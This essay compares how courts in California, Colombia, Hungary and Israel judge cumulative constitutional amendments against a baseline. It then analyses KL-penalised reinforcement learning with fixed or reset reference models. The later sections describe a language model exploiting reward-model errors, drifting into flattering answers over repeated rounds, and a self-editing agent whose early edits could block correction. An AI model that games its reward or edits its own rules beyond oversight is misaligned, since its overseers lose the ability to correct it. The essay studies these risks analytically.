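Joe Mathews and Mark Paul argued in *California Crackup* (2010) that successive reforms like these had made the state close to ungovernable. Voters still held the Legislature responsible for the state's finances, even though it had lost much of its control over them. This view was common well before their book. The Public Policy Institute of California reported in a 2004 foreword that observers often put term limits near the top of the state's systemic problems, along with the initiative process and the two-thirds vote then needed to pass a budget.

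Opponents of term limits had predicted some of this in court, arguing that inexperienced legislators would lose power to the governor and to lobbyists (Lucas 1991, *Legislature v. Eu*). The court upheld Proposition 140, apart from its pension cuts for sitting legislators. It reasoned that term limits would change who sat in the Legislature but not what the Legislature could do. Chief Justice Lucas also noted that a revision would have been hard to pass, because two-thirds of each house would have had to support limits on their own careers.

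There are good reasons to doubt that these initiatives transformed the state. An early form of the two-thirds budget rule dates from 1933, long before Proposition 13. Voters have also reversed or loosened some of the restrictions. In 2010 they let the Legislature pass budgets by a simple majority, and in 2012 they let members serve up to twelve years in one house. The Legislature can still raise taxes when enough members agree, as it did with the fuel tax in 2017. The case for structural change is strongest for local government, where elected councils can no longer impose a tax without voters' approval.

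In 2024 the court had to decide whether one more such initiative went too far. The Taxpayer Protection Act would have required voters to approve every new or higher state tax. It would also have made elected bodies, instead of government agencies, set most public fees, and let voters challenge those fees by referendum. Its sponsor said it was similar to the earlier initiatives and asked how it was any worse.

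In *Legislature of the State of California v. Weber* (Liu, 2024), all seven judges agreed to keep the measure off the ballot. Liu explained that a measure can be a revision because of its combined effects, even if no single part would be. For example, limits on local taxes matter less if the state can make up the money, but this measure also restricted the state's ability to do so. The court considered the combined effects of the parts of only one measure. If the sponsor had proposed the parts at separate elections, the court would have had to decide how much the earlier ones counted.

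Liu's opinion suggests that the answer could depend on the subject, because Liu compared different parts of the measure with different baselines. For state taxes, Liu used the system in place since the state's founding, in which the Legislature could impose taxes without a popular vote. For spending, Liu used the law as earlier initiatives had left it. The 1979 cap had arguably restricted the Legislature more than the new limits would, so the new limits added little to the case for calling the measure a revision. For fees, the sponsor wanted to restore an older system in which legislators set all fees. Liu compared this with modern practice, in which agencies set many fees, and found a large change.

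The choice of baseline matters most for spending. If an earlier restriction makes the next one count for less, a series of initiatives can go further than any of them could alone. The sponsor's argument about taxes would have had the same effect, but the court rejected it by looking back to the founding. Asking how much a measure would disrupt the current government is reasonable, but it doesn't show how far the government has moved.

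Before the 2024 ruling in *Legislature v. Weber*, SCOCAblog complained that the court had never defined the basic governmental plan and was measuring changes "without a ruler". It proposed borrowing from India's basic structure doctrine, so that judges would start with the principles that connect the constitution's provisions. It also reported that critics suspected the court of protecting its own power more readily than anyone else's. The ruling weakens that suspicion, since it mainly protected the Legislature and the agencies. SCOCAblog's *Legislature v. Weber is about power* interprets the ruling as a defence of each branch's core powers.

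### Colombia and the third term

Colombia's Constitutional Court has ruled on two successive changes to the same rule, which makes its choice of baseline easier to see. The 1991 constitution has no unamendable clause and lets the court review amendments only for procedural errors. But in ruling C-551 of 2003, the court reasoned that the power to reform the constitution doesn't include the power to replace it, so Congress would exceed its power by replacing it. The court classed this as a procedural error. Critics find that classification strained, because judges have to examine an amendment's content to decide whether it replaces the constitution.

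To apply the doctrine, the judges identify an essential element of the 1991 constitution and ask whether the amendment replaces it with something opposite or entirely different. Congress may therefore weaken an essential element but not replace it, and the judges have to decide when weakening becomes replacement.

Colombia's 1991 constitution allowed a president one four-year term and no return to office. In 2004 Congress changed the limit to two terms, in time for the sitting president, Álvaro Uribe, to run again. The court upheld the change in ruling C-1040 of 2005. It stressed that the amendment allowed only one re-election, that voters would still choose freely, that a special law would protect the opposition during the campaign, and that the courts and other bodies that check the president would keep their powers. The court struck down one clause, which would have let a high administrative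 court write the campaign rules if Congress failed to.

Uribe won a second term in 2006, and supporters then collected signatures for a referendum to allow a third. Congress passed a law calling the referendum, but the court struck it down by seven votes to two in ruling C-141 of 2010. Some of its reasons were procedural: the organisers had spent far more than the law allowed, and Congress had changed the wording after citizens signed it, so that Uribe could run again immediately. These faults were serious enough to stop the referendum, so the outcome didn't depend on the replacement doctrine alone.

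But the court also held that a third term would replace essential parts of the constitution, including the separation of powers and the regular alternation of presidents. It considered the effect of twelve years in office, not just the four the referendum would add. The 1991 constitution had combined a four-year presidency with staggered terms for other officials, so that no president could choose most of the officials meant to check the presidency. A president who stayed twelve years could influence the choice of nearly all of them.

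The first change raised the maximum time in office from four years to eight, and the second would have raised it from eight to twelve, so a limit of four years per step would have allowed both. The third term would have raised the maximum by half relative to the rule then in force, but tripled it relative to the 1991 rule. In 2005 these two baselines were the same, because the 1991 rule was still in force. They differed only at the second step, when the court counted the first change as part of the total.

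Counting the total doesn't show where to stop, though. The president appoints five of the seven members of the central bank's board and can replace two of those five in each term. Counting the finance minister, who also has a seat, a president could fill three of the seven seats in one term and five in two. On this measure, the president gained control in the second term, which the court had allowed. In 2005 the judges had given weight to the bank and similar bodies keeping their formal powers, but that is little guide to who will be using those powers eight years later.

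By 2010 the Constitutional Court also could no longer cancel the 2004 amendment, because Colombians have only a year to challenge an amendment. It stayed in force even after the Supreme Court convicted a former member of Congress, Yidis Medina, in 2008 of taking bribes for a vote in favour of it. The Constitutional Court could take the earlier change into account only by refusing the next one.

Uribe accepted the ruling and left office that year. In 2015 Congress restored the ban on re-election and added that only a referendum started by citizens, or a constituent assembly, could lift it. A later Congress therefore can't lift the ban itself, unless it is allowed to amend that restriction first.

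### Amendment or dismemberment

The legal scholar Richard Albert has tried to draw the line in a way that works for any constitution. His *Constitutional Amendments* (2019) opens with a question, repeated in *A Symposium on Richard Albert's Constitutional Amendments*: "When is a constitutional amendment an amendment ..." For Albert, a true amendment corrects or develops a constitution within its existing framework. If a change conflicts with that framework by altering a fundamental right, a basic structure or the constitution's identity, he calls it a "dismemberment", even if everyone else calls it an amendment.

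A dismemberment, in Albert's sense, isn't necessarily bad. Albert's examples include the amendments that ended slavery in the United States and promised equal protection of the laws. Albert doesn't want judges to forbid such changes, but thinks they should by default need the same kind of agreement that was needed to adopt the constitution. This is close to California's system, where a revision is lawful but has to take the harder route.

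After a series of changes, it is hard to decide what the "existing framework" is. If it means the constitution as people understand it now, each accepted change becomes part of the standard for judging the next. After a few years of two-term presidents, a third term conflicts less with what Colombians are used to. But if the framework is the original text, the standard may be one that nobody wants to keep. A new amendment on racial equality would look like a dismemberment if judged by the US Constitution of 1787, which accommodated slavery, although it would fit the constitution as it has stood since the Civil War.

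A possible compromise is to keep the baseline fixed until people change it through the harder procedure. Abolishing slavery would then reset the baseline if it had enough support, but a series of easy amendments would not. California's judges haven't followed that rule. In 2024 they included the 1979 spending cap in the baseline for judging spending limits, although it had passed as an ordinary initiative, yet they compared the tax rules with those of the state's founding. Colombia's court came closer to the rule in 2010, when it left the second presidential term in force but still judged the third against the 1991 design.

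## Hungary and Israel: lawful steps judged one at a time

Colombia's judges could consider an earlier amendment when judging a later one because they still had the power to review amendments. Hungary's parliament took that power away from its judges. From 2010 it passed a long series of constitutional changes, and several of the early ones made later ones easier to pass or harder to challenge. Israel's government announced a comparable series in January 2023, and the Supreme Court struck down the first step a year later.

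### Forty-six votes short

When communism ended, Hungary's politicians kept the Stalinist constitution of 1949 but amended it so heavily that it became a democratic one. Kovács and Tóth (2011), in *Hungary's Constitutional Transformation*, describe how little the amended constitution restrained a large majority. Parliament had a single chamber, and two-thirds of its members could amend any provision without a referendum. The president was weak and the country had no federal states, so the main check on parliament was the Constitutional Court, whose judges parliament also elected by a two-thirds majority.

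The two-thirds rule was supposed to make government and opposition agree on important changes. But the electoral system could give one party two-thirds of the seats for little more than half the votes. In April 2010 Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, and its small Christian Democratic ally won 53% of the votes and 263 of the 386 seats, five more than they needed to amend the constitution.

One clause still prevented Fidesz and its ally from writing their own constitution. The coalition that governed from 1994 to 1998, which also had two-thirds of the seats, had added a rule requiring a four-fifths majority in parliament to settle how a new constitution would be prepared. Fidesz and its ally were forty-six votes short of the 309 they needed in the 386-seat parliament. On 5 July 2010 they repealed the clause by a two-thirds vote.

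The amendment deleted only one sentence about procedure, and nobody's rights changed that day. But the change was structural, because a government no longer needed support from part of the opposition to start on a new constitution.

### Can an amendment rule amend itself?

The political scientist Andrew Arato objected that two-thirds of parliament can't repeal a clause requiring four-fifths. If they can, the clause never protected anything. His opponents reply that the clause covered only a resolution on preparing a new constitution and didn't mention its own repeal, whereas the two-thirds rule covered every article. A two-thirds majority had also created the clause, and it is hard to see why one such majority should bind all later ones. Arato better explains the clause's purpose, but its wording favors his opponents.

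Both rules were in Article 24, so the majority had used one paragraph of the amendment article to delete another. The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross thought that an amendment article could not authorise its own replacement. In *On Self-Reference and a Puzzle in Constitutional Law* (1969), he considered an article that allows the constitution to be changed only by procedure P. People use P to replace it with an article that allows only procedure Q. Claiming that the new article is valid because the old one authorised it means reasoning from "only P can change the constitution" to "only Q can change the constitution". A valid argument can't lead from a true premise to a conclusion that contradicts it.

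Ross knew that countries replace their amendment rules and that people accept the result. He explained this by an unwritten rule above the constitution: obey the authority that the amendment article sets up until it names a successor, then obey the successor, and so on. No procedure in the constitution can amend that higher rule. H. L. A. Hart and others gave a simpler answer, which is to add dates. If "only P" was the rule until Monday and "only Q" has been the rule since Tuesday, the two rules don't contradict each other.

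Peter Suber, in *The Paradox of Self-Amendment* (1990), took the contradiction seriously but denied that logic decides what counts as law. He held that a changed amendment rule is valid if the people who live under it accept it as valid. He also invented Nomic, a game in which every move is a proposal to change the rules. Some rules start out "immutable", but the players can vote unanimously to make one mutable and then change it like any other mutable rule.

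Suber's account fits the Hungarian case better than Ross's higher rule, which doesn't settle Arato's dispute about which majority held the authority. The repeal became law because parliament, the president and the courts treated it as law. A locked rule therefore stays locked only while the people applying the rules respect the lock. Software has the same weakness if an agent's own code decides which edits are valid.

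### The steps to 2013

Fidesz could make constitutional changes without waiting for a new constitution. Kovács and Tóth count ten changes to the old one within half a year, and there were about a dozen by the time parliament replaced it.

Some of Hungary's steps looked modest or even popular. One of the first reduced parliament from 386 seats to at most 200. A smaller parliament needed new constituencies and a new electoral law, and the Fidesz majority wrote both. Fidesz won two-thirds of the seats again under that law in 2014, with about 45% of the votes.

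Another amendment raised the vote needed to elect the chief prosecutor from a simple majority of parliament to two-thirds, and lengthened the term from six years to nine. The official reason was to make the prosecutor more independent. But if no successor won two-thirds, the incumbent would stay in office, so a later government with only a simple majority couldn't replace him. The prime minister appointed the head of a new Media Authority, who also got a nine-year term and the power to issue binding decrees.

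The most important changes concerned the Constitutional Court. Each party in parliament used to have one seat on the committee that nominated the court's judges, so the government needed support from other parties. The majority gave itself seats in proportion to its size, and could then nominate and elect judges on its own. In October 2010 the court struck down a retroactive 98% tax on large severance payments. Within weeks, parliament barred the court from reviewing tax and budget laws on most grounds and passed a new version of the tax. In 2011 parliament enlarged the court from eleven judges to fifteen and chose the four new judges.

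With the four-fifths clause gone, Fidesz and its ally could also write a new constitution alone. Parliament adopted the Fundamental Law in April 2011, a year after the election and without a referendum. The new constitution kept the two-thirds rule for amendments and also required a two-thirds majority to change many ordinary policies, including parts of tax and pension law. It ended any citizen's right to ask the Constitutional Court to review a law. According to Kovács and Tóth, such requests had made up the great majority of the court's cases.

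The court still resisted sometimes. In December 2012 it struck down much of a list of "transitional provisions" that parliament had attached to the Fundamental Law, because it found that many of them weren't transitional. In March 2013 parliament responded with the Fourth Amendment, which put most of those provisions into the Fundamental Law itself. The amendment also cancelled the legal force of the court's rulings from before 2012 and limited its review of amendments to checking whether they had followed the correct procedure.

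When the ombudsman challenged the Fourth Amendment, the court replied that it had no power to judge the amendment's content. India's Supreme Court had struck down a similar ban on such review in *Minerva Mills*, relying on an earlier ruling, but Hungary's judges had already declined in 2011 to review the content of amendments. Fidesz had also chosen most of the judges by the time of the ombudsman's challenge.

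From that point, parliament could reverse any ruling it disliked by passing an amendment that the court couldn't examine. In April 2025, to support a ban on Pride marches, it passed the fifteenth amendment, which put children's "moral development" above nearly every other right, including the right to assemble.

A limit on the length of each amendment would have blocked the Fundamental Law, which replaced the whole constitution at once. The repeal of the four-fifths clause and all the early changes to the court determined who could write the next constitution and who could object to it, but the limit would probably have allowed them because each took only a few sentences.

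### The Frankenstate

Hungary's government often answered foreign critics by naming another European democracy with the same rule, and it was often right about the rule. Kim Lane Scheppele, an American scholar of Hungarian constitutional law, explained in *The Rule of Law and the Frankenstate* (2013) that this answer isn't enough because a government can assemble an abusive state from parts that work well in healthy democracies, much as Frankenstein made his monster from parts of ordinary bodies. She was criticising the checklists that international bodies use to assess a country one institution at a time. An abusive state may pass every item, because the harm comes from how the rules work together.

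Hungary's parliament elected constitutional judges by a two-thirds vote, had a single chamber, and was chosen under an electoral system that gave the largest party a far larger share of seats than of votes. Together, these features let a party alliance with 53% of the votes choose the judges and rewrite the constitution they applied. Germany has the same two-thirds rule, but no German party has ever held two-thirds of the seats, so parties have to agree on the judges. Denmark's parliament also has a single chamber, but the government can't amend the constitution without a new election and a referendum. Britain's electoral system also gives the largest party far more seats than its share of the vote, but Britain has no court that can strike down an act of Parliament. The toy agent's two edits about emergencies also did harm in combination.

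A reviewer can consider all the rules together and work out what a party with, say, 53% of the votes could do under them in one term. In Hungary in 2010, such a party could do almost anything, and anyone could have worked this out before the election from the two-thirds rule and the electoral law. This avoids testing every combination of rules, which isn't practical because twenty rules form 190 pairs and about a million possible groups.

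A reviewer who looked only at the combination of rules would call Britain more dangerous than Hungary, because a British government can change any constitutional law by a simple majority and often has a large majority in the House of Commons on well under half of the votes. The combination shows how far a government could go, but judging how far it is likely to go takes other evidence, such as how it has used its powers so far. Scheppele had three years of such evidence about Fidesz.

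### The same majority in other hands

On 12 April 2026 Tisza, a new party led by Péter Magyar, defeated Fidesz. *Magyar's Constitutional Moment* (Sadurski, 2026) reports that Tisza won 54% of the votes and 70% of the seats, while Fidesz won 38% of the votes and 26% of the seats. Four years earlier, Fidesz had won 54% of the votes and 67.8% of the seats. Sadurski calls the two results mirror images, though turnout was much higher in 2026, at 79%.

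Tisza began using its two-thirds majority almost at once. In June, parliament limited prime ministers to eight years in office. The limit counts past service, so in practice it bars Orbán from returning, according to *Nowelizacja Konstytucji Węgier* (2026) by the Polish research institute OSW. It will also apply to Magyar, as Bayer (2026) notes in *Verfassungsänderung in Ungarn*.

The next target was the president, Tamás Sulyok, whom Fidesz's majority had elected in 2024. Magyar announced the seventeenth amendment to the Fundamental Law on a Monday in late June, and the public had until that Saturday to comment. The draft would end Sulyok's term, retire constitutional judges over seventy and limit how long people could sit in parliament (Népszava, *Alaptörvény-módosítás*, 2026). Parliament passed it on 13 July (ABC News, *Hungary passes constitutional amendment to remove Orbán-era president*,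 2026).

Sulyok signed the amendment that removed him. He said that he respected the letter of the law and had no choice, according to The Irish Times' *Hungary’s president steps down after new government passes constitutional amendment* (2026). The Fourth Amendment, which Fidesz introduced in 2013, helps to explain why. It removed a check that could have protected Sulyok, Fidesz's own president, by letting presidents send amendments to the Constitutional Court only over their procedure, not their content.

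The Hungarian changes turned out to be reversible, at least on paper, but this depended on luck. Fidesz had required a two-thirds vote of parliament to replace its officials and policies, but it had also kept an electoral law that could give the winner two-thirds of the seats. If Tisza had won 60% of the seats, it could have formed a government but not amended the Fundamental Law. Reversal also took sixteen years, and changing the text back doesn't undo everything that happened under it. Sadurski's account of those years includes the capture or expulsion of independent universities, which an amendment alone can't restore.

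Hungary could change course because millions of voters whose values Fidesz couldn't rewrite took the amending power away from it. An agent that edits its own rules has no equivalent of an election, so its drift can be reversed in the same way only if someone else can take over the power to edit, and an early edit may prevent that.

Tisza's use of the same route raises the question of how to tell repair from further damage. Some of its methods resemble those of Fidesz. It has passed amendments quickly and aimed them at particular people, and Amnesty International criticised it for using its own two-thirds majority to elect a new constitutional judge in July. Its aims may be quite different. On the day of the judge's election, the government published a bill that would let the court's judges, rather than parliament, choose the court's president and would restore earlier guarantees of the court's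 control over its budget (Népszava, *Maga választhatná meg elnökét az Alkotmánybíróság, nem pedig az Országgyűlés*, 2026).

A measure of distance can't separate these cases without a baseline. Letting the judges elect their president is one more change when compared with the Fundamental Law of 2011, but a return to earlier practice when compared with the constitution before 2010. The retroactive term limit is new compared with either. Even with a baseline, distance doesn't show whether a change is good. Someone still has to decide whether it leaves the country's checks on power stronger or weaker.

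Magyar's government now wants to replace the Fundamental Law. In early December 2026 it published a bill on how to prepare a new constitution and invited comments until 15 January. The bill would create a forty-member advisory body. The governing party would name ten members, the opposition groups in parliament six and parties outside parliament four (Molnár, 2026, *Már lehet véleményezni az alkotmányozási folyamatról szóló jogszabályt*). Civil organisations would name seven, the legal professions and the chief prosecutor three, and law faculties and research institutions ten. Magyar expects the work to take about a year and wants the next election to be held under new electoral rules.

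The governing party would name only a quarter of the body's members, and the political scientist Gábor Török sees self-restraint in the plan. But the body can't decide anything, and the government will write the final text, as Gábor (2026) reports in *Így készül az új alkotmány*. The old four-fifths clause was a stronger restraint because it let opposition parties block the process.

The remaining check is a referendum on the final text. Bódog (2026) reports in *A Miniszterelnökség szerint tudják tartani az ígéretet* that Magyar has said the process might therefore fail. The referendum gives voters a power they didn't have in 2011, but it doesn't require agreement across parties, since the people who elected Tisza could approve its constitution without anybody else. Lóránt Horváth, who heads a lawyers' group, has asked for a constitution that the losers of the next election could also regard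 as their own. Illik (2026) reports in *„Nem szexi téma az alkotmányozás, de azzá lehet tenni”* that his group and a civil organisation proposed a working group on the process in August and still had no reply in October.

### Israel's announced series

Israel's constitutional rules are even easier to change than Hungary's. Its founders couldn't agree on a constitution, so in 1950 the Knesset, its single-chamber parliament, decided to enact one in parts, called Basic Laws. With a few exceptions, a simple majority can amend them by the same procedure as any other law. Hostovsky Brandes and Roznai cite an Israeli think tank's study, which found that Israel changes its constitutional rules faster than any other country.

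In January 2023, days after Benjamin Netanyahu formed a new government, Justice Minister Yariv Levin announced a plan with five main parts:

- The Supreme Court would need a special majority of all its judges to strike down a law.
- A majority of Knesset members could override such a ruling.
- The government would control the committee that selects judges.
- Ministers would appoint their own legal advisers, who until then had been state employees.
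- The court would lose much of its power to review government decisions for "reasonableness".

Levin argued that unelected judges had taken too many decisions away from elected politicians. Chief Justice Esther Hayut called the proposals a plan to crush the justice system, and huge protests followed. The government then tried to pass the plan piece by piece instead, starting with the reasonableness amendment.

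Under the reasonableness test, judges looked at which considerations an official had taken into account and how much weight the official had given each one. They had applied it to matters as different as missile shelters for schools near Gaza and the withholding of disability payments. Its most disputed use was on appointments. Critics, including some who weren't allies of Levin, said that judges were replacing the government's judgement with their own. The test also had an effect without any lawsuit, because government lawyers used it to warn ministers which decisions a court might overturn.

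Narrower reforms were available. Yoav Dotan, a conservative law professor and long-standing critic of the reasonableness test, suggested exempting only policy decisions by the full cabinet. President Isaac Herzog proposed exempting cabinet policy and ministerial appointments, as part of an interdependent package that paired a concession on one check with safeguards elsewhere. On 24 July 2023 the Knesset chose the broadest version, which barred every court from considering the reasonableness of any decision by the government, the prime minister or a minister, including a decision not to act. All 64 members of the coalition voted for it, and the opposition walked out.

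### Eight votes to seven

All fifteen judges of the Supreme Court ruled on the case on 1 January 2024. At least twelve held that the court may strike down a Basic Law in extreme cases, when the Knesset denies Israel's core character as a Jewish and democratic state. Eight held that this amendment was such a case and was void. The court had never before struck down an amendment to a Basic Law on this ground.

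The majority depended on two judges, Hayut and Anat Baron, who had retired in October 2023 and could vote only because the law gave them three months to finish pending cases. Without them, the amendment would have survived by seven votes to six.

The petitioners had asked the court to judge the amendment as the first step of Levin's plan. Hayut refused, saying that courts don't examine bills before they pass, partly because nobody knows their final form. Justice Isaac Amit said that the dangers looked far greater in light of the whole plan, but he found the amendment harmful enough by itself and left open the question of its combined effect. The majority relied on the amendment's sweeping terms, which covered even arbitrary or extremely unreasonable decisions.

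Later events partly support Hayut's caution. Levin's original plan would have given the coalition control over the selection of judges. The law that the Knesset passed in March 2025 instead gave the coalition and the opposition each a veto over new Supreme Court judges, and weakened the influence of the sitting judges. If the court had counted the original plan in January 2024, it would have counted something that never became law. But the ruling, along with the protests, may have persuaded the government to moderate its plan.

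*Four years on, Levin’s judicial overhaul leaves Israel divided* (Zimuky, 2026) reports that by July 2026 Levin had failed to enact much of the original plan, although the fights over judges, the attorney general and the court's powers had strained the legal system. Before the election of 27 October, he promised to reshape the Supreme Court if the right won, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Yariv Levin vows to reshape Supreme Court if Right wins Israeli elections*. The right did not win, and a bloc led by Gadi Eisenkot has a majority with the support of Arab parties. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel's Knesset advances bills repealing Netanyahu’s judicial overhaul laws* reports that the new Knesset has begun advancing repeal bills.

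### Judging the series

Hostovsky Brandes and Roznai try to answer the question Amit left open. They had already argued in *Democratic Erosion, Populist Constitutionalism and the Unconstitutional Constitutional Amendment Doctrine* (2019) for aggregate review, in which a court judges each amendment together with those before it. A minor change could then be unconstitutional if earlier ones had removed most of the other checks. They compare such a change to the grain of sand that turns a collection of grains into a heap.

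This doesn't help with the first amendment in a series, when there are no earlier ones to add up. Their later article proposes that a court should strike down even a first step if the country's democracy is gradually eroding, there is clear evidence that further steps are coming, and the amendment directly threatens a key safeguard, such as the courts or the government's independent legal advisers.

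The second condition answers an objection that applies to most gradual harms. In Enoch's salami cases, a court can apparently allow the first step and stop a later one, but it can't if the first step removes its power to stop later ones. Hungary is the clearest example, since its parliament restricted the court's jurisdiction and chose most of its judges before passing the Fourth Amendment.

Hayut's objection about speculation concerns the first condition. Hostovsky Brandes and Roznai reply that nobody in Israel had to guess. Levin had published the plan, bills containing other parts of it had passed the first of three votes, and one minister had described the reasonableness amendment as the "salad bar" before the main course. These facts are good evidence of intention but weaker evidence of what would become law, as the 2025 law on selecting judges later showed.

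The condition also rewards secrecy. If Levin had proposed only the reasonableness amendment and hidden the rest of his plan, a court would have had much less reason to stop it. Hostovsky Brandes and Roznai accept that hidden plans are harder to detect, and suggest that judges learn the common warning signs from other countries. For instance, after Poland lowered its judges' retirement age, the European Union's highest court found a breach of judicial independence. A similar proposal elsewhere deserves a close look, though it may be innocent.

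A judge applying the two conditions in July 2010 would probably have allowed Hungary to repeal the four-fifths clause. The repeal made all the later changes possible, but it didn't affect the court, and the government hadn't published a plan like Levin's. By 2013 there was plenty of evidence of a pattern, but the judges no longer had the power to act on it. Aggregate review seems most likely to work when a few steps are on record and the court is still independent, a period that lasted perhaps a year in Hungary.

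The assessment also depends on where one starts counting. Levin's supporters could start in 1995, when the Supreme Court ruled that Basic Laws are superior to other laws and that judges may strike down laws that conflict with them. Judges had also developed the reasonableness test themselves, from a broad power to grant relief "for the sake of justice". The amendment takes back a little of what the court had gained if the count starts in 1995, but is the first cut into an established system if it starts in 2022. Hostovsky Brandes and Roznai acknowledged in 2019 that gradual change makes the benchmark hard to identify.

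In their later article, they partly avoid this problem by looking at which checks remain instead of how far the country has moved. Israel has one legislative chamber, no federal states and a government that usually controls the Knesset, so the court is nearly the only check on the government. Weakening that check is dangerous whichever year is used as the starting point. The same amendment might do little harm in a country with a strong second chamber. This approach makes the starting date less important, but judges then have to decide how many checks a democracy needs, and people disagree about that too.

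The objection of judicial overreach is harder to answer. Under the proposal, judges should be most suspicious of amendments that limit judges, and they could block an otherwise valid amendment because of what politicians might do next. A court could use the same reasoning to protect its own privileges, a worry that India's basic structure doctrine also raises.

Hostovsky Brandes and Roznai reply that a court must be able to protect itself before it can protect anything else, and that they don't want it to block every reform. They say a court should have upheld Dotan's narrower version, even as a first step. This limits their proposal, but the judges would still be the ones applying the limit.

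The new repeals in both countries will test whether people apply such standards evenly. A court that judges the direction of change should be lenient when a government restores checks on itself, though opponents will dispute what counts as restoring, while a court that judges the quality of the process should treat both sides alike. Hostovsky Brandes and Roznai criticised the reasonableness amendment partly because the Knesset rushed it through in three weeks. Tisza passed the removal of Hungary's president about three weeks after announcing it. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Repealing Legislation in the Newly Elected Knesset* already discusses whether the new Knesset's fast-track repeals are justified and what the Supreme Court might do about them.

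## Training with a moving reference point

Constitutions rarely name a baseline, so judges have to argue about which one is right. Engineers who train language models have to choose one, because their code compares the model with it. Some keep it fixed throughout training, and others replace it with the current model every few hundred steps. A few have tried both on the same task and published the results.

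### A price on moving away

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes answers to prompts, a scoring system gives each answer a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-reward answers more likely. The reward may come from a program that checks a maths answer, or from a reward model, a second network trained to predict which answers people prefer. Reward models make mistakes, and a language model trained only for reward may learn to exploit them. Engineers therefore usually subtract a penalty from the reward for moving away from a reference model. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the reference is usually the version of the language model that has just finished learning from example answers.

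The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL. For each answer the trained model produces, the calculation takes the natural logarithm of the ratio of the trained model's probability for that answer to the reference's. The KL is the average of these logarithms over the trained model's answers to all the prompts. It is zero if both models give every answer the same probability, and positive otherwise. If a model stopped giving half of the reference's answers and became twice as likely to give each of the others, its KL would be about 0.69. KL therefore measures how much the model's behaviour has changed, regardless of how many weights changed.

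The algorithm maximises the average reward minus a penalty of β times the KL from the reference model. The penalty doesn't cap the KL directly, so the model can still move a long way if the gain in reward outweighs it. But with a fixed reference, the penalty does limit where training should end. The best model scores at least as high on the combined objective as the reference, whose KL is zero, so its KL is at most its gain in reward divided by β. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and β is 50, the KL at the optimum is at most 0.02, however long training lasts.

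### What the rounds add up to

If p is the reference's probability of an answer, q is the trained model's probability of it and r is its reward, this objective is the average of r − β log(q/p) over the trained model's answers. This equals −β times the average of log(q / (p × exp(r/β))), so the best model has q proportional to p × exp(r/β).

Let Z be the sum of p × exp(r/β) over all possible answers. Dividing by Z turns these products into probabilities that add up to 1, and the objective becomes β log Z minus β times the KL between the trained model and this new distribution. The first term does not depend on the trained model. The KL is never negative and is zero only when the trained model matches the new distribution. Training to the optimum therefore multiplies each answer's probability p by exp(r/β) and divides by Z. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026)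 gives the same derivation and calls the result an "exponential tilt" of the reference.

Suppose the engineers make this model the new reference and train again. The next round multiplies every probability by exp(r/β) once more, so after n rounds each answer's original probability has been multiplied by exp(nr/β), apart from the rescaling. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) point out in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that n rounds with a penalty of β have the same optimum as one round with a penalty of β/n. For example, a hundred rounds with a strict penalty of 50 have the same optimum as one round with a penalty of 0.5. As the number of rounds grows, the effective penalty approaches zero.

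Suppose that 1% of the original model's answers to a prompt are of some unusual kind, and that this kind earns 0.69β more reward than the rest. Each round then doubles its odds:

| Round | Share of answers | KL from the previous version | KL from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| 2 | 3.9% | 0.007 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 7.5% | 0.014 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 13.9% | 0.024 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 24.4% | 0.039 | 0.58 |
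| 6 | 39.3% | 0.054 | 1.14 |
| 7 | 56.4% | 0.060 | 1.92 |

The unusual answer becomes the most common one in the seventh round, even though no round more than doubles its odds. With a fixed reference and the same β, its share would rise no higher than 2%.

Much smaller differences in reward can also have large effects over many rounds. Suppose a reward model gives flattering answers 0.1β more reward than equally good plain ones. One round raises the share of flattering answers from 1% to 1.1%, which hardly anyone would notice. After a hundred rounds, the odds of a flattering answer have grown about 22,000-fold, and more than 99% of answers are flattering.

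If the reward changes between rounds, the exponents add up, so rewards that favour opposite answers cancel out, as the toy agent's random tweaks did. But engineers often use the same reward for a whole training run, so every round pushes the model in the same direction.

The tilt multiplies each answer's probability by some factor, so an answer with zero probability under the original model stays impossible. This invariant protects very little, because a language model normally gives every possible answer at least a tiny probability.

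### KL doesn't add up like a distance

The KLs of the seven rounds in the table add up to about 0.20, but the final model's KL from the original is 1.92. The total can exceed the sum of the steps because KL isn't a true distance, so even the toy agent's weak guarantee doesn't hold here.

Suppose a model's only output is a number that follows a bell curve, and training can move the curve but not change its width. Moving it by d standard deviations produces a KL of d²/2, so a shift of 0.2 standard deviations produces a KL of 0.02. After a hundred such shifts in the same direction, the curve is 20 standard deviations from where it started. Its KL from the original is 20²/2, or 200, although the KLs of the individual shifts add up to only 2. Capping the KL from the original at 0.02 would instead have kept the curve within 0.2 standard deviations of its starting point.

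Before any shift, about 2.3% of outputs are more than two standard deviations above the original average. The first shift already raises this share to 3.6%, and ten shifts raise it to 50%.

A drift budget that added up the KL of each round would therefore be a bad one. With a cap of 0.02 per round, a budget of 2 allows a hundred rounds at the cap, which can produce a final KL ten thousand times as large as the cap. Adding up square roots works better. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any event can differ between two models by at most the square root of half their KL, and the total change over several rounds is at most the sum of the changes in each round. A KL of 0.02 allows a change of up to ten percentage points per round, so the guarantee is useful for a few rounds but rules nothing out after ten.

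### Why engineers reset anyway

A fixed reference holds back useful changes as well as harmful ones. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) describe this problem in *Scaling Up RL*. At NVIDIA, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 16,000 GPU-hours on tasks that a program could score, such as maths, coding and logic puzzles. As the model moved away from its reference, the penalty for doing so could dominate the training signal, and the updates shrank. When they simply extended the first run, the model's scores on programming-contest problems fell sharply.

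They responded with what they call a hard reset, making a recent version of the model the new reference and clearing the optimiser's memory of past updates. The scores then began to rise again. The full training took eight runs, and they reset again when scores on held-out problems fell or levelled off. By the end, the model had gained 14.7% on maths, 13.9% on coding and 54.8% on logic puzzles.

The improvement can't be attributed to the resets alone, because the training data, the reward, the number of answers per prompt and the length limit also changed between runs. Some of the gain on puzzles came from learning to put answers in the required format, which the original model often failed to do even on easy problems. The penalty was also very weak, with a β of 0.0001. If rewards run from 0 to 1, this guarantees only that the KL at the optimum is below 10,000, so even the fixed reference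 barely constrained the model.

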